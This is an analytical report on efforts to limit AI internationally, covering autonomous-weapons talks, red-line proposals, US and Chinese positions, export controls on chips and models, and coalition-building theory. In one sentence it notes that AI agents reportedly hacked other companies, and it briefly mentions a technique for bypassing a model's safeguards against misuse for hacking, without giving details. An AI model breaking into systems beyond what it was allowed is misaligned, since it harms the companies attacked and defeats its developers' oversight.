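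A group of willing states could start a freestanding process. It could set its own voting rules and limit full participation to governments committed to a treaty, as the landmine negotiators did in Oslo in 1997. It would need countries prepared to host and pay for the talks. The seven sponsors of the October proposal are plausible candidates, and one of them, Ireland, hosted the final cluster munition negotiations. Norway, which started those talks, asked in October for "a strong negotiation mandate" on autonomous weapons.

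The risk is that the main developers and many of their allies will not join the treaty. Allies that did join would face a harder version of the old problem of joint operations with non-members. If Sari's broad reading of the September definition carried over into the treaty, a member that sent radar data to an American targeting network might be supplying part of a banned weapon. A narrower definition would reduce that problem, but it might let governments keep networked weapons by arguing that no single component was autonomous.

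Supporters can begin negotiations elsewhere without leaving the CCW. On 14 November, before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition bans. Such a process might also produce concessions in the CCW, as the Oslo Process did in 2007. But it would stretch small delegations across two sets of talks, and governments reluctant to join could say they were waiting for the CCW's report in 2028.

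## International limits on AI and the response of leading developer states

The Geneva talks of 2026 dealt with one military use of AI. Other proposals would limit AI systems in general, including the civilian models that companies sell to offices, hospitals and governments. The leading developer states, whose companies build the most capable models, are mainly the United States and China. The European Union adopted its AI Act without them in 2024. The act is binding in 27 countries and bans some AI practices. By early December 2026 no coalition beyond the EU appears to have agreed on binding limits without the two powers, though about 20 governments had begun asking for international oversight.

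### Who has proposed limits, and what they would forbid

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no one may do with AI, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some signatories work for companies that a treaty would restrict, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

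The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them. The examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Leaving the definitions to later talks probably made signatures easier to collect, but it gave governments no text to negotiate. The campaign also says that all 193 UNESCO members have already adopted the ban on mass surveillance, but they did so in a recommendation, which is not legally binding.

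Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a full agreement. Their November 2025 text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap the computing power used to train a model, ban research towards AI far more capable than people, and track AI chips to check compliance. The researchers wanted the United States and China to lead the coalition, but conceded that the political will did not yet exist. Their plan therefore depends on the two governments that would be missing if other states negotiated a treaty without them.

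The nearest thing to a coalition of smaller states began on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable at any given time. The call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed dangerous thresholds.

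Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Framework conventions usually set general duties and leave the detail to later agreements, as the CCW does with its protocols. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan said it was too late to ask for a pause, but he wanted institutions that could set safeguards. Norway and Finland hosted an online leaders' meeting on 28 October. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for sharing lessons from serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

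On 9 November six governments signed a declaration in Paris alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. All six governments except France had also signed the September call.

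| Proposal | Supporters | What it would forbid or require | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 300 individuals and 90 organisations | Prohibited uses and behaviours, still undefined | International agreement with enforcement |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence, November 2025 | Its authors; no government | Training above a computing limit, and some research | Treaty led by the United States and China |
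| Norwegian–Finnish call, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing before release, incident reports, possibly a new institution | Political appeal |
| UN framework convention, September 2026 | Singapore | Common rules and testing standards | Treaty |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups | Shared evaluations and independent checks | Political declaration |

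None of the government proposals names an AI system that states would have to give up, whereas the Brussels declaration of 1997 committed its signatories to a comprehensive landmine ban. Norway, which started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, may be preparing to do more. It will put the safety of frontier AI first when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In November it also agreed to work with Britain on international AI governance, as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

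### The American rejection of global governance

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, where he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried at the previous summit, in Paris, to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists "the rejection of global governance" among his themes.

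The New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety. MeriTalk noted that the new wording matched the Trump administration's positions. American diplomats may not have written the wording, however, since the Indian hosts and many other governments also wanted investment.

The United States still works through some international groupings. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. By August 2026 the initiative had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a related American statement on AI opportunity. Of Pax Silica's seven founders, only Australia and Singapore signed the Norwegian–Finnish call at its launch.

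### China's organisation in Shanghai

China responded with its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to China's State Council. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Cuba; The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also named the last two. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the agreement had 38 signatories.

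A week after the founding, China released a position paper for a UN meeting on digital security. In it, China said countries had the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing AI, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A government could still choose to accept limits, but the principle is hard to reconcile with inspections or thresholds set by an outside body. Kratsios's appeal to "real AI sovereignty" has much the same problem. Both powers defend each state's freedom to make its own rules, which most benefits the states that have frontier developers to regulate.

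The State Department responded to WAICO by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of its AI statement, warning them against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, countries that also joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both. Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026), published in China's Global Times, called the demand coercive.

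The draft letter resembles the American paper of October 2016 that urged NATO allies to vote against nuclear ban talks, but it is weaker evidence of pressure. In mid-August it was still undated and unsent, and it named neither China nor WAICO. Its target was a rival bloc, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Washington had a safety treaty in mind. However, the draft's phrase "duplicative initiatives" is vague enough to cover such a treaty, and a government that had received the letter might hesitate to join any other initiative.

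The United States and China could also limit AI between themselves. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' next meeting. But when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on nothing significant, according to Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

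*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals, and that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. If that is the American plan, smaller states may wait a long time for a deal between the two. The historical claim is too strong, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has always given nuclear-armed members different duties from other members.

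### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The main American arrangement is domestic and voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to try to keep their products from hacking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

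The accord has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who might sit on it, The Straits Times reported.

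Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". That slightly understates the value of the audits, which could embarrass a company if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But the audits set no red line, because they check only whether a model does what its designers intended. A model built to break into networks would pass if it broke into the ones its makers intended. None of the reported terms caps how capable a model may be, although about two weeks earlier company leaders had made commitments on a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

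The US government has a separate voluntary process for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, which only participating companies would see. Other governments would find it hard to rely on tests whose terms they could not read.

The accord may have been a counter-offer to the Norwegian–Finnish call, made eight days earlier, and Singapore's proposal, made three days earlier, but domestic politics explains it at least as well. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies, midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. An American diplomat citing the accord as a reason to refuse treaty talks would be better evidence of a counter-offer than the timing.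 Even if the accord was not meant as a counter-offer, it could be used as one later, as the Pentagon's cluster munition policy was in 2011.

### Where the weapons analogy fails

When Mozambique joined the landmine ban and cleared its fields, its farmers became safer whether or not the United States had signed. A ban on dangerous AI would not protect its members in the same way. If a company in a non-member state lost control of a model that could break into computer networks, a Norwegian hospital would be at risk no matter how strict Norway's laws were. The nuclear ban is a closer comparison, because a nuclear war would also harm countries that had renounced the weapons.

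This problem affects some red lines more than others. A country that forbids mass surveillance by AI, or chatbots that pose as people, protects its own residents wherever it can enforce the law. But limits on building dangerous models have little value unless the developers comply. A treaty without the United States and China would therefore achieve the least on the more ambitious proposals.

An AI coalition would also have little to give up, whereas members of the cluster munition ban had large stockpiles to destroy. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Destruction would also be harder to verify. An army can count its shells and blow them up, but anyone can copy a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen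 models, for example, more than three billion times in six months.

AI is also a general civilian technology, so limiting it could sacrifice civilian benefits in a way that scrapping cluster bombs does not. A model that helps to design vaccines, for example, may also help to design pathogens. A treaty would have to set limits by capability or use and rely on tests that developers understand better than inspectors do. Stigma would also be weaker. Pension funds could drop the few makers of cluster munitions at little cost, but dropping the largest AI companies would mean giving up much of the stock market and the office software they use.

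A coalition could be helped by the fact that only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas dozens of countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Paris declaration shows that governments can deal directly with some of those companies, even when their home governments stay away. However, only two of the six signatories of the White House Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, were on the Paris list on 9 November. Companies can also withdraw from a declaration, and their home governments can forbid them to honour it.

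### What a clause on joint operations would mean for AI

America's allies wanted Article 21 of the cluster munition ban to cover times when their troops fought beside Americans, but an AI treaty would need a similar clause for everyday cooperation. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Allies that share intelligence or plan operations with American forces will increasingly receive work that those systems helped produce. Civilian ministries are exposed too, and in November Nordic and Baltic ministers issued a joint statement on their countries' overreliance on a few digital providers.

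Suppose a treaty bars its members from developing or using any model that has not passed an independent evaluation, and from helping anyone else do so. The United States does not join, and a US company releases a model without the evaluation.

| Situation | Nearest cluster munition case | What changes with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Dutch officer at an American headquarters reads a target list that the model drafted | Serving in a coalition that might use the weapon | The officer relies on the banned system without operating it |
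| A ministry's supplier replaces an approved model with the new one overnight | Using the weapon itself | The ministry breaks the treaty without making a decision |
| An army returns corrections that the company uses to train its next model | Assistance with production | Ordinary use of the product may help to build a prohibited one |
| The company runs the model in a data centre on a member's territory | A foreign stockpile | The model may serve customers in many countries at once |

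If an AI treaty copied Article 21's rule against a member using the weapon "itself", the ministry would break the rule without having done anything deliberate, while the army whose data improved the next model might not break it. Reading the clause broadly would make this worse by allowing assistance in any military operation. Reading it narrowly would oblige members to ask which model had produced each piece of intelligence, and an ally might refuse to answer.

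A workable clause could let members' forces receive the results of a non-member's model while forbidding them to run the model or supply data for training it. Ministries would need contracts that gave them notice before a supplier changed models and time to find a replacement. In the hardest case, the only model that could defend a country's networks would not have passed the evaluation, and the government would still have to choose between the treaty and its security. A clause that let it keep the model during an emergency would allow the kind of exception that the landmine negotiators refused to give Venezuela.

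## Chips, computing power and AI models as leverage

In the weapons cases, American leverage came mainly from bases, joint operations and promises of protection. Countries that joined the landmine ban did not need American landmines, but those that joined a treaty limiting AI would still need chips, cloud services and models, the best of which are mostly American. The United States could therefore also withhold commercial products that hospitals, banks and armies use every day. China has similar leverage through its control of some raw materials.

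### What the United States could withhold

The main American instrument is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence to export particular goods, software or technology, and refuse to grant one. The bureau usually imposes this requirement by publishing a rule, but it can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

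| Withheld | Legal instrument | Speed | What the target could use instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Licence requirement, by rule or letter | Immediate for new shipments if by letter | Chips already installed, Chinese chips, rented capacity abroad |
| Cloud computing | Export conditions on data centres that buy American chips | Weeks or months, while operators check their customers | Local data centres, though many also run on American chips |
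| Access to models | Letter to the developer | Hours | Rival models, or open-weight models that anyone can download |
| Updates and support | Licence requirement for related software and technology | Immediate, but the damage builds slowly | Existing versions, with growing security risks |

Chips already in a data centre keep working after a cut-off, so the target would fall behind gradually. Replacing them with Chinese chips is also risky, because in May 2025 the bureau issued guidance warning industry about using certain Huawei chips.

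Washington has tested its power over updates and support the least. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on chips for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing such chips "until further notice", so the bureau evidently believes it could order them to stop.

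### The tiered chip rule and its withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy unlimited numbers of advanced chips. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. All other countries would have a quota.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the quota at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double it by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department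 of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the bureau would presumptively approve licences up to the quota and deny them beyond it. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

By offering to double the quota, Washington made public what a country would gain by agreeing with it. The offer did not mention treaties on AI, but "technology security" could be interpreted to include them.

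The list of 18 allies suggests, however, that earlier disputes over disarmament had little effect on which countries were included. It included Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the nuclear ban that the United States had urged governments to leave. It left out Poland and the Baltic states, which had refused to join the ban. The stated criteria were shared security interests and measures to prevent the resale of chips to forbidden buyers.

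The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau stopped enforcing the rule and promised to repeal it formally later. Its May 2026 guidance still referred to a policy of non-enforcement, so the rule had apparently not been repealed a year later.

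### Selling the American "stack"

The administration preferred to promote exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 led to a programme for selling the "full AI technology stack", which combines hardware, models and software. The Commerce Department had selected the first 33 packages by mid-November 2026 and was due to open applications for specific foreign sales on 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department had started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

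Large buyers negotiate separate deals. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, a third of them for Qatar's national AI company and the rest for American-run data centres there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will monitor security conditions, including rules on remote access, "on an ongoing basis". Such deals arguably give Washington more leverage than the old quotas did, because it can set different terms for each buyer and slow authorisations during a dispute.

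A week earlier, on 15 November, the bureau had issued a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to close that route. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. Commerce issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, without the usual notice and comment. It targets companies from embargoed countries, but the same checks would work against customers from any country Washington added to the list.

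### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The United States showed its control over AI models most clearly on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer.

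The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government and the company were already in conflict, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic. The stated reasons do not include any foreign government's policy.

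On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review noted that one of the two provisions the order cited covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But the order took effect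 within hours and ended after 18 days, well before most lawsuits would finish. Winning in court a year later would do little to help a government that lost access during a cyberattack.

The June order was a clumsy tool for coercing one country, since it cut off Americans too. A narrower order would be easier to carry out, because AI companies already restrict their services by country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, but not the use of a private letter.

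Withholding models could also obstruct the testing that a coalition wanted to require. The EU gained access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after American organisations did. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Threats over digital rules and controls on rare earths

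On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations that he said discriminated against American technology companies. He wrote on Truth Social that unless they removed these measures, he would impose substantial additional tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips. This is the closest American precedent for punishing a state over its rules for technology, although it was a threat rather than an export rule. The measures he objected to cost American companies money, as an AI treaty might.

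Such threats can work. Two months before the post, Canada dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it, though the leverage there was access to the American market, not the supply of chips.

China's main leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce required export licences for seven of them in its Announcement No. 18. On 9 October, in Announcement No. 61, the ministry claimed control over some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A month later, China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a truce with Washington but kept the April controls.

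Those measures were part of a trade war between the two powers. A small coalition's position might be closer to Japan's in September 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that month, traders reported that rare earth shipments to Japan had stopped for about two months. China denied imposing an embargo, and an unannounced stoppage at customs is hard to prove or challenge.

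### Has any state been punished for supporting an AI limit?

No state appears to have been denied chips, cloud services, models or support because it backed an international limit on AI. The United States did not give that reason in any of the rules, letters or deals described here. The public record could be incomplete, since "is informed" letters are private and officials can leave a licence application unanswered.

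The November chip rule probably covered Singapore because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China, although Singapore is the one case where the timing might suggest retaliation for supporting AI limits. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety in late September 2026. Seven weeks later, the rule imposed new licence requirements on Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and gave companies 90 days to obtain licences for pending sales. Lutnick cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, which is plausible because American policymakers were already examining whether some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed had gone to China. The rule also left out Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada and Australia, which had all signed the September call for control of frontier AI. If Commerce had wanted to punish supporters of AI limits,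 it would very likely have included the two countries that organised the call.

The absence of cases in which a country was punished for joining a binding agreement is only mildly reassuring, because outside the EU no such agreement exists yet. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 told partners to choose between the American and Chinese AI groupings, so officials had at least considered making membership conditional.

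### What the targets could withhold in return

The United States designs the leading AI chips but depends on other countries to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and Japan provides essential materials and equipment. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that restricting models while relying on allied suppliers should have "a limited shelf life".

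This leverage would work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines, factories could keep using those they already had, whereas an American order to a model developer could take effect the same day. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, which makes them unlikely to use their position in a dispute over an AI treaty.

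A large market can protect its members better than a small one. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the US review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case decisions. AI Frontiers attributes Nvidia's permission to sell to China partly to the size of the Chinese market. The EU could make a similar case for its 27 members, but Norway or Singapore alone could not.

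AI companies also need places to put their chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a data centre owned by its competitor xAI. A country with cheap electricity and quick planning approval could therefore become valuable to developers. But Europe has high energy costs and slow planning, and the Qatar agreement shows that American companies have other options. A data centre is expensive to move once it is built, which gives the host country some leverage, but the host also depends on Washington for replacement chips.

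Open-weight models offer the quickest protection against losing access. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry has downloaded, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* suggests that the gap between the leading closed and open models may be quarters rather than years. But running a large model still takes chips, and many of the best open models are Chinese, so a country might exchange one dependence for another. A coalition that required independent testing before release would also have a problem if its backup model had never been tested.

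### The cost of being an unreliable supplier

Cutting off some customers gives the rest a reason to look for other suppliers. Two days after the June order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

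Cameron Kerry was the acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry recalls that the leaks prompted a search for alternatives to American technology, and that the distrust outlasted subsequent reforms. The European Union's top court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States. Kerry counts 46 countries now putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, and thinks the June order undercut the administration's own export programme.

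Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the order could have caused only some of the distrust. Buyers did not abandon American suppliers either, since Qatar signed its chip agreement five months later. Japan's response to the 2010 rare earth stoppage is a better guide to what a supplier loses in the long term. Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. That was a real loss for China, though Japan still depended on Chinese supplies.

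A threat also harms the supplier more if it becomes public, because a public cut-off alarms every customer. A delayed licence may alarm only the country waiting for it, so a supplier that wants to punish a small state has a reason to do it quietly.

### When would a state join?

A government considering an AI treaty could compare the benefit of joining with the punishment it expects. If *B* is the benefit, *L* the loss from being cut off and *p* the chance of that happening, it should join when:

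*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a state gains 2 by joining and loses 10 if it is punished, measured in the same unit. At a 30 percent chance of punishment, the expected loss is 3, so the state stays out. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 1, so it joins. The break-even point is 20 percent.

A larger coalition can lower each member's chance of being cut off. For example, a supplier might be willing to cut off only three states, because it loses sales and goodwill each time. Suppose every member is equally likely to be chosen, and states will join only if their chance of being cut off is below 20 percent. No state would join a coalition of ten, where the chance is 30 percent, but all would join a coalition of 30, where it is 10 percent. The coalition needs more than 15 members to bring the chance below 20 percent.

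Each government's decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Thirty governments might be willing to join together, yet all stay out because each fears being among the first ten. A treaty can reduce this problem by taking effect only after a set number of countries ratify it, as the nuclear ban did with 50. This keeps early members from being bound alone, but they can still be punished as soon as they sign, so a joint signing by enough countries would help more.

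A larger coalition does not protect its members if the supplier can punish them all with one measure that costs it little. The June order reached every foreign user through a single letter. If a supplier would treat all members alike, the chance of punishment could stay at 30 percent whether the coalition had ten members or 100. The supplier would lose more sales as more countries joined, but not many more if they were small customers.

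A supplier can also put pressure on a treaty's weakest members. The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 restricted military aid to countries that joined the International Criminal Court, a treaty body the United States opposed. The act exempted NATO members and other major allies, and the president could waive the restriction for governments that promised not to hand Americans over to the court. The court had about 90 members by July 2003, when Washington suspended aid to some 35 countries. The size of the membership did little to protect countries that were neither exempt nor willing to make that promise. A poor country with no chip factories and a small market could face the same treatment over an AI treaty, even if France and Germany had also joined.

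A larger coalition might also provoke more pressure. The United States could ignore ten small states, but a treaty covering the EU, Japan and India would affect much of its AI companies' foreign revenue. Washington would then have more to lose from a confrontation, but also more reason to stop the treaty before it grew that large.

Members could reduce the loss by sharing computing power, keeping tested open models ready and agreeing to retaliate together. If these measures cut the loss from 10 to 6, the state facing a 30 percent chance of it would have an expected loss of 1.8 and would join. It would have to believe that the other members would keep their promise to share, even though much of the shared capacity would run on American chips and Washington could make future licences depend on refusing to share.

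Real governments cannot calculate so precisely, because they do not know how likely punishment is. The benefit of an AI limit may also be small if the leading developers ignore it. Some governments would refuse a gamble even if it looked good on average. A health minister whose hospitals relied on one American model to defend their networks might consider even a 10 percent chance of losing access to it too high.

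## What the cases have in common and where they differ

When Canada and Norway took landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW, they engaged in what political scientists call contested multilateralism. Morse and Keohane (2014) use the term for cases in which states, international organisations or campaigners use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. The institution can be a treaty, an organisation or an informal network, and challengers can use an existing one or create their own.

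The holdouts are harder to classify. They sometimes responded to a ban by moving the subject back to the older forum, but they also bargained inside the new talks, lobbied allies one at a time and issued policies of their own.

### Morse and Keohane's definition

Morse and Keohane set three criteria. An institution with established rules must already exist in the field. A dissatisfied coalition, whether or not its members belong to that institution, must shift its efforts to another one, so disputes within a single institution do not count. The second institution's rules or practices must conflict with those of the first or significantly modify them.

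In regime shifting, the coalition moves an issue to another existing body with a more favourable mandate or decision rules. In the 1980s, developed countries wanted stronger patent protection than developing countries would accept at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. They moved the issue to the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization and got the agreement they wanted in 1994.

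In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new institution. *Varieties of contested multilateralism* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2016) gives the example of a marine mammal commission that Norway, Iceland and Greenland set up in 1992 because they objected to the international moratorium on whaling. Norway later used the same method to create a prohibition rather than escape one, when it led the campaign to ban cluster munitions.

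A coalition that cannot change an institution from within needs an outside option, meaning another forum that would serve its interests. Without one, the institution carries on as before. If the coalition has one, Morse and Keohane would normally expect the institution to adapt, because it stands to lose authority. They say it may still not adapt if its members don't believe that the coalition is able or willing to go elsewhere, or if veto players, who can stop a change they dislike, block the reform. In either case, contested multilateralism becomes possible.

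Morse and Keohane describe such challenges but do not claim to explain when they succeed. They suggest, but do not test, that challenges should be more common where an institution needs unanimity to change its rules.

### Do the terms fit weapons bans?

Morse and Keohane's account fits the breakaway processes well. They classify the landmine and cluster munition bans as competitive regime creation and point out that the challengers acted against the dominant military powers. Opponents in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) blocked a stronger rule, and Canada and Norway had an alternative because they could host a conference.

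Morse and Keohane's account needs a change of emphasis to fit the bans. They expect a coalition to find outside options more easily if it includes states with large resources. But a weapons ban needs fewer resources than most institutions, since a host, some money and enough willing governments can produce a treaty. They also describe all the challengers in their examples as developed countries, although about a third of the participants at the 1997 landmine conference were African.

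Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl distinguish dissatisfaction with an institution's policies from dissatisfaction with its political structure. Supporters of the bans had both complaints, because the rules on mines were weak and the consensus rule kept them weak. The policy complaint was probably the main one, since Norway announced its own conference on cluster munitions only after the CCW had failed to agree on a mandate.

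The nuclear ban combined the two forms. Its supporters first moved the subject to the UN General Assembly, an existing body where they could win a vote. The Assembly then convened a conference that produced a new treaty. Whether the ban conflicts with the NPT is disputed, but it at least modifies the older rules, since the NPT does not forbid its five nuclear-armed members to possess the weapons.

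Morse and Keohane accept that a challenge may be mainly symbolic at first. In 1976 the General Assembly passed a resolution disapproving of International Monetary Fund loans to South Africa. It could not stop the loans, but it may have helped change opinion in a way that later led to restrictions. So far the nuclear ban resembles that resolution more than it resembles the landmine ban.

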